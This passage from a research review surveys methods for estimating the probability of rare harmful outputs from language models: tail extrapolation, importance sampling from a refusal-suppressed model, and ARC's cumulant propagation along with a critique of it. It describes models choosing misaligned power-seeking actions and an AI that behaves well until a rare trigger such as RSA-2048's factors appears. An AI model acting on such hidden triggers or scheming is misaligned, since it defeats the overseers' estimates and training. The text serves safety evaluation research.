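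If the target's logit is fixed at 3.4, it is the largest only when every other logit is below 3.4, which has a probability of 8.7×10⁻⁸. The normal fit gives 1.7×10⁻³, about 20,000 times too high.

GLD's fitted constants can correct for an error that is the same for every token, but not one that varies this much between tokens. Real logits also depend on each other through the context. A token might have the highest logit only after one unusual pattern of inputs, and this rare mode would have almost no effect on the mean and variance.

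### Extrapolating from the largest values

Extreme-value methods fit a curve to only the largest observations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies such a method to the elicitation probability of a query, the probability p that the model's response shows a given behaviour. Most queries have a very small p, and much of the risk therefore comes from the few queries with the largest p.

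Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries with scores above ψ is nearly linear in ψ when ψ is large. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it. For comparison, they also fit a normal distribution to all the scores using only the mean and standard deviation, which provides another test of a two-cumulant method on trained models.

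Most of their tests concern requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with many more, up to 90,000 for the largest elicitation probability. Another set of tests asked how often a system prompt, which sets the model's role, would lead it to choose a misaligned action such as seeking power. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

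| Quantity forecast | Straight-line tail | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a threshold (from 1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Fraction of system prompts leading to a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the fraction of queries above a threshold, the straight line is typically off by a factor of 6 and the normal fit by a factor of 11,000. The normal fit also underestimated the largest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. With only 100 queries, its error in the second row was smaller, at 3.31. More data would have reduced sampling noise, so the normal fit's main fault is probably the shape of its curve, although the larger test sets also required predicting rarer events.

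The straight line depends on only the ten highest scores, and Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. They also assumed that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. A type of query too rare to appear among the first 1,000 would not affect those ten scores.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study how a model's outputs vary when the query is fixed. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

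To estimate small probabilities with fewer samples, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from the unsafe version and estimate the probability as the average of

(probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the sampling model) × h,

where h is 1 if another model judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights dominate the average. They therefore mix the two models' token probabilities, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

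The method's estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

This check does not extend far into the tail. If an event occurs 10 times in 10,000 samples, the 95% confidence interval for its probability is roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answers in the ordinary samples. Ordinary sampling cannot confirm some of their far smaller estimates, such as 5.0×10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4. Importance sampling is right on average, but if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer the original would give, most individual estimates will be too low.

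The estimated probability also depends on how a request is worded. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase that same request 25 times, the highest estimate was 1.5×10⁻³, 300 million times the estimate for the original wording. They then used estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But this extrapolation was much easier than those of Jones and colleagues, because the remaining paraphrases were of the same requests and only a little more than twice as numerous.

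Other researchers have adapted further sampling methods from statistics and physics:

- Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, tilt the distribution of outputs towards the rare event and sample from it by a random walk. Their experiments concern the readability of children's stories.
- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* returns to Wu and Hilton's single-token setting. It splits the event into a series of score levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each to the next. Four steps with a probability of 1% each, for example, give 10⁻⁸.
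- *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares its method with that of Angell and colleagues, using 14,336 samples for each on the task of generating toxic stories. Its reference probability of 1.24×10⁻⁵ comes from about a million ordinary samples. That amounts to only 13 toxic stories, so the reference has a standard error of 28%.

These methods need a way to measure progress towards the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that the ideal measure would be the probability that the event will happen, given the tokens so far. But before the first token, this is the very probability to be estimated. Training a model to predict it is also hard, because an event with probability μ occurs only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs.

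### The case for estimates without a bad example

Importance sampling fails if no search can find an example of the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so a sampling method will return zero. But one can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of a given hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding an input that produces it.

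Multiplying probabilities, as in ARC's example of a detector with 20 directions, can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Neyman and colleagues point out that if three independent conditions each hold once in a million inputs, about three million samples are enough to estimate the probability that all three hold, which is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples.

An estimate of this kind could also help with training. If it is differentiable with respect to the model's weights, developers can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad examples and training on them, as developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an estimate that needs no bad examples might lower the probability of failures that nobody can find.

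Cumulant propagation does not require an example of the bad output, but so far it works well only on networks with random weights. Neyman and colleagues do not expect it to work even on a network with two layers of weights if the second layer is trained, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones. Modelling one layer at a time can also lose essential information. ARC describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. The output is always 1, but a layer-by-layer method that cannot model the function treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimates the probability of a 1 as one half.

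For the two-layer network, ARC proposes to give the estimator the coefficients of the network's Hermite expansion as "advice". One can use these coefficients to write the output's cumulants as an infinite sum. Neyman and colleagues think that an algorithm running alongside training could learn the coefficients, but they had not found an efficient way to approximate the sum in general. For deeper networks, ARC suggests that the advice might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though it does not think this idea works quite as stated.

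### The missing test of higher cumulants

Nobody appears to have published a test of using third or higher cumulants to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from a trained language model. Both GLD and the normal fit of Jones and colleagues use no cumulants beyond the variance. In the closest work, ARC used cumulant propagation to train one small network to imitate another. This method did not outperform ordinary training, and ARC did not measure tail probabilities.

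A basic test, which would take little compute, is to measure the skewness and excess kurtosis of GLD's logit difference on the same 65,536 samples and apply the Cornish–Fisher formula. If the difference were close to normal, the standard errors of these two statistics would be about 0.01 and 0.02. At a probability of 10⁻⁷, this noise would change the estimate by a little under 60%, which is small compared with GLD's typical 12-fold error. Strong skewness or a rare mode would make the noise larger, and the formula might then fail for the reasons it fails elsewhere. But the test would at least show how much of GLD's error comes from stopping at two cumulants.

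### Whether good estimates are possible

The most detailed published criticism comes from David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, in *Low Probability Estimation*. He doubts that good estimates are possible for realistic behaviour. His example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". The model could reach this ending by so many unlikely routes that he sees no way to add up their probabilities. He also points out that Wu and Hilton's experiment was a negative result for ARC's approach, since importance sampling outperformed it.

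Even a perfect understanding of a model would leave out facts about the world that affect how often rare outputs occur. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8×10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2×10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what users write, and the model's weights may not contain that information.

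ARC usually answers that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows". Matolcsi replies that he spent a year at ARC trying to understand this standard and still cannot explain it. If the standard means the probability that a scheming model explicitly assigns to its opportunity, extracting that belief is a separate and older problem, and following distributions through the network does not obviously help.

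He also describes how an adversary could defeat even a perfect estimator. In an example he credits to Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any input distribution that people can write down today gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so the correct estimate of bad behavior is also astronomically small, and training against it would change nothing. This is a strong objection to relying on the estimate alone, because the problem lies in the choice of inputs, which a better estimator can't fix. ARC had already acknowledged the problem and hopes to include whatever the AI knows about its future inputs in the estimate, but it has no method for doing so.

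ARC has since answered some of the other points. The results on random networks show that a method without sampling can beat sampling on rare outputs, at least in those networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that the distribution of real inputs has to come from data. It argues that this is safe because the world, unlike a model's weights, has not been optimised to look good to its examiners. It also proposes watching the whole training process, since a finished network's workings could in principle be hidden from any feasible analysis. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the matching sampling principle extends beyond sampling, so that reasoning about a network, given its training history, can match any other way of estimating its behaviour. They call this bold because it would let researchers predict how often one chess program beats another without playing any games.

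None of this is yet a method for trained language models. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice. Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, writes in *returning to arc* (2026) that its plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is about as easy as finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and a significant chance of learning within 6 to 12 months if the approach has failed.
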